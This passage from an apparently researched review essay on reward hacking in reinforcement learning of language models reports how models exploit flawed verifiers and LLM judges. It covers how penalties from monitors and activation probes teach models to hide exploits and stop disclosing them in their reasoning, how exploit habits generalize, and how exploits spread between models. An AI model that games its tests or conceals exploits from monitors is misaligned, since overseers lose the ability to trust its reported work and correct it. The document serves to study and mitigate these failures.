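Out of 40,960 training attempts, 36.90% is about 15,100 exploits and 0.06% is about 25. The policy also solved more than twice as many new tasks, on a measure that hidden exploits could not inflate. In this experiment, then, the patches removed exploitation rather than just hiding it.

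Removing whole tasks failed because exploits appeared first on the hard tasks. By step 55, the procedure had discarded 251 of the 256 tasks. Developers face this problem less if they discard exploitable tasks before training, as Reflection AI did with millions to choose from.

The researchers built both the loopholes and the detectors, so a production environment would probably contain exploits that their detectors miss. They spread 20 training runs over nearly as many conditions, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the result makes it more plausible that Qwen's policy had really improved, because removing the reward for exploits produced a real improvement here, as measured by an independent count.

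### Exploits that become harder to see

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers forbid models from exploiting loopholes but leave the loopholes open. They trained four open models on hard programming problems, using a verifier with three known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes, and its five versions ranged from asking the model to exploit them to forbidding it. A stricter verifier that the three exploits could not fool checked the results but did not affect the reward.

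The prohibitions delayed exploitation and modestly reduced it, but did not prevent it. Under every version of the prompt, the share of solutions that passed the ordinary verifier rose during training, while the share that passed the strict one stayed near zero. The problems were so hard for these models that almost all the reward for passing came from exploits. Unlike a patch that closes the loophole, a prohibition leaves that reward available.

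The prohibitions also affected how often the models disclosed their exploits, but the effect varied by model. In its written reasoning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B acknowledged 97.7% of its exploits under a neutral prompt and none when the prompt told it not to exploit the verifier. Gemma-3-12B still acknowledged 88.6% under the prohibition. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B acknowledged only 2.0% even under the neutral prompt, so its disclosure rate could hardly fall further. Low disclosure after an intervention therefore does not by itself show that the intervention caused it. The strict verifier and a simple detector could still find the exploits in the code.

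Penalizing visible signs of exploitation can teach a policy to conceal it. Lu and colleagues show where the incentive comes from. Suppose a piece of code exploits the verifier for a reward of $\tilde r$, and a monitor that also reads the accompanying text cancels the reward with probability $m$. The expected reward is

$$\tilde r\,(1-m)$$

Suppose code that exploits the verifier earns a reward of 1, or 0 if a monitor flags it. If the monitor flags it 90% of the time, the expected reward is 0.1. The same code with text that the monitor flags 40% of the time earns 0.6 on average, so training favors that text. If the reward depends only on what the code does, changing the text doesn't affect it. In one experiment, a monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 1% of exploits after step 67, and the policy ended up exploiting slightly more than it did with no penalty.

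A repair system removes the immediate incentive to avoid detection, because the policy keeps its reward even if the system detects the exploit. A delayed incentive remains, because exploits that the detector misses are never patched and keep earning reward, while detected ones stop once patched.

In an early comparison of training penalties, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* found that the best methods gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, about the same performance as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in exploitation. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran longer tests on the same model in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs for each condition. Their coding environment let the model replace the function that tested its answers. They counted a run as exploiting if exploits came to outnumber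 correct answers or if correct answers nearly disappeared.

Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard problems exploited the loophole. Most runs still did so with a penalty from an LLM judge or from a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Policies trained under the judge's penalty were only slightly better at programming than the untrained model, and those trained under the probe's penalty were slightly worse.

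The runs with a probe distinguish the first two claims about hiding. The policy first turned to exploits that the probe had always missed. Its activations changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores only after exploitation had become common. An audit early in training would have found that the probe missed some exploits, and a later one would have found that the policy had become harder to detect.

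Wong and colleagues also created artificial monitors that made mistakes at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors that had scored as high or higher before training. A policy can't learn to rely on random mistakes, and the average reward can still favor honest work. In the coding environment, a correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for code that ran. If the penalty is 3 points and the monitor is right 90% of the time, an exploit earns

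$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt by a policy that solved 35% of the problems earned about 1.25, even allowing for false alarms. At 20%, the model's solve rate when training began, the same arithmetic gives about 0.8, so exploiting earns as much reward as trying. Real monitors make systematic mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, so their accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well they will work.

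A penalty should not be judged by the number of exploits alone. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from three earlier runs and used it as a penalty in seven new ones. The penalty suppressed exploitation, but the probe still became worse at detecting it from the policy's activations. If training had continued or the task had changed, the probe might have been less useful than the low exploit count suggested.

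Patches to written rules can also make exploits harder to see, even without a monitor. In the simulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, the surviving exploits often looked more compliant with the rules as patches accumulated.

### A habit that outlasts a particular exploit

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed that can separate knowing how to exploit verifiers from being inclined to do it. It contains about 750 coding problems, a flawed verifier for each of 26 types of exploit, and a secure verifier for comparison. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13.

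Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were similarly able to find the new exploits, each finding about 35% when the prompt asked them to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. If a policy resembles GPT-OSS, patching the 13 exploit types it has practiced will probably leave it prone to using others.

EleutherAI's result is evidence that a habit of exploiting can generalize, but not that it survives patching, because EleutherAI taught the exploits by example and never closed them. It had first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, which learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. But Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole in every unmonitored run on Wong and colleagues' standard problems, so how fast a model learns to exploit depends on how easy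 the loophole is to find, not only on the model family.

A model can learn to exploit a verifier from the training examples that come before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how exploits emerge in a small testbed, tested several remedies, all of which brought exploitation below 20%. Only penalties and removing exploits from the earlier training examples preserved performance on the real task. With the exploits removed from those examples, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the verifier still had its loophole.

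Lu and colleagues come closest to testing whether a policy trained with patches still tends to exploit loopholes. On 120 new tasks with open loopholes, a policy trained without any countermeasure exploited them in 83% of its attempts, while one trained with repairs to similar verifiers never did. They report that repair also eliminated exploitation on another 64 tasks with two kinds of leak absent from training.

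In that run, however, repairs began before exploitation could spread. Without repairs, it took off at about step 72. The result shows that early patches can keep a model from learning to exploit a verifier, but it doesn't show that late patches can undo what the model has already learned. Developers who discover an exploit after thousands of steps have to do the latter, which is harder.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning whose exploits shifted when developers blocked them. After the developers closed off project history, policies used the network instead. The paper's lesson is "Close the property, not the symptom." A general habit of exploiting loopholes would explain this shift, but so would ordinary training, which favors whichever remaining behavior earns the most reward.

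One exploit can replace another even without a patch. Lyu and colleagues planted two phrases in a policy's training examples, both of which an LLM judge tended to accept. In three of the six such runs, the policy first exploited one phrase and later replaced it with the other, although nobody had blocked the first. Researchers would therefore need to compare a patched run with an unpatched one before attributing a new exploit to a habit that outlasted the patch.

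A model can also pick up exploits from another model's solutions without being trained on them. Hu and colleagues showed other models five accepted solutions from one of their exploiting policies, all for different problems. Claude Opus 4.7 then submitted exploits of the same kind on 73.6% of new problems, and GPT-5.5 on 0.2%. When exploits were passed from one model to the next, they sometimes persisted after the original policy was no longer involved. Patching a verifier and retraining one policy may therefore not stop the exploitation if the policy's old solutions remain in a shared codebase.

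### Whether hiding depends on the kind of scorer

An audit can miss exploits of either kind of scorer, but exploits of verifiers are easier to count independently. Hu and colleagues wrote a second program that ran the submitted code without the components the exploits used. They checked 400 of the exploits they had confirmed with this program, and all were genuine.

The obvious way to check a learned scorer is with another language model, but that model may make the same mistakes. Wong and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy fell by 43% over training in three runs against it. On the same policies' answers, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, so using a different judge for the audit would have recovered only a small part of the loss. A reviewing model can also lose its independence by seeing the first verdict. Hu and colleagues found that most of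 their reviewing models accepted more exploits when they could see that the code had passed the flawed verifier.

Learned monitors seem more likely to teach concealment, but not always. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the same language model failed as a monitor when it read the policy's reasoning and succeeded when it read only code without comments. What the monitor read mattered more than whether it was a program or a network. Wong and colleagues' judges saw comments and explanations along with the code, which may partly explain why they did worse, although those runs were also longer.

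The task's scoring method made less difference. Wong and colleagues used two environments without a test suite. One rewarded medical answers for agreeing with a doctor but gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. The other used an LLM judge as part of the score for short biographies. A simple judge penalty did not reduce exploitation in the biographies. With a stronger judge, a more sensitive threshold and easier tasks, exploitation fell by 86.2 percentage points. Similar changes reduced it by 23.2 points in the medical environment. Wong and colleagues caution that no method fully prevented exploitation without reducing performance.

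A habit of looking for exploits belongs to the policy, so it could form under either kind of scorer. Harder tasks led to more exploitation under both. With Wong and colleagues' flawed verifier, 60% of unmonitored runs on easier problems exploited the loophole, compared with all of those on harder problems. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs of experiments with LLM judges, changing only the difficulty of the mathematics problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. The likely reason is that an exploit on a hard problem is often the only rewarded answer in its group, which is also why impossible tasks are harmful. This applies to both kinds of scorer.
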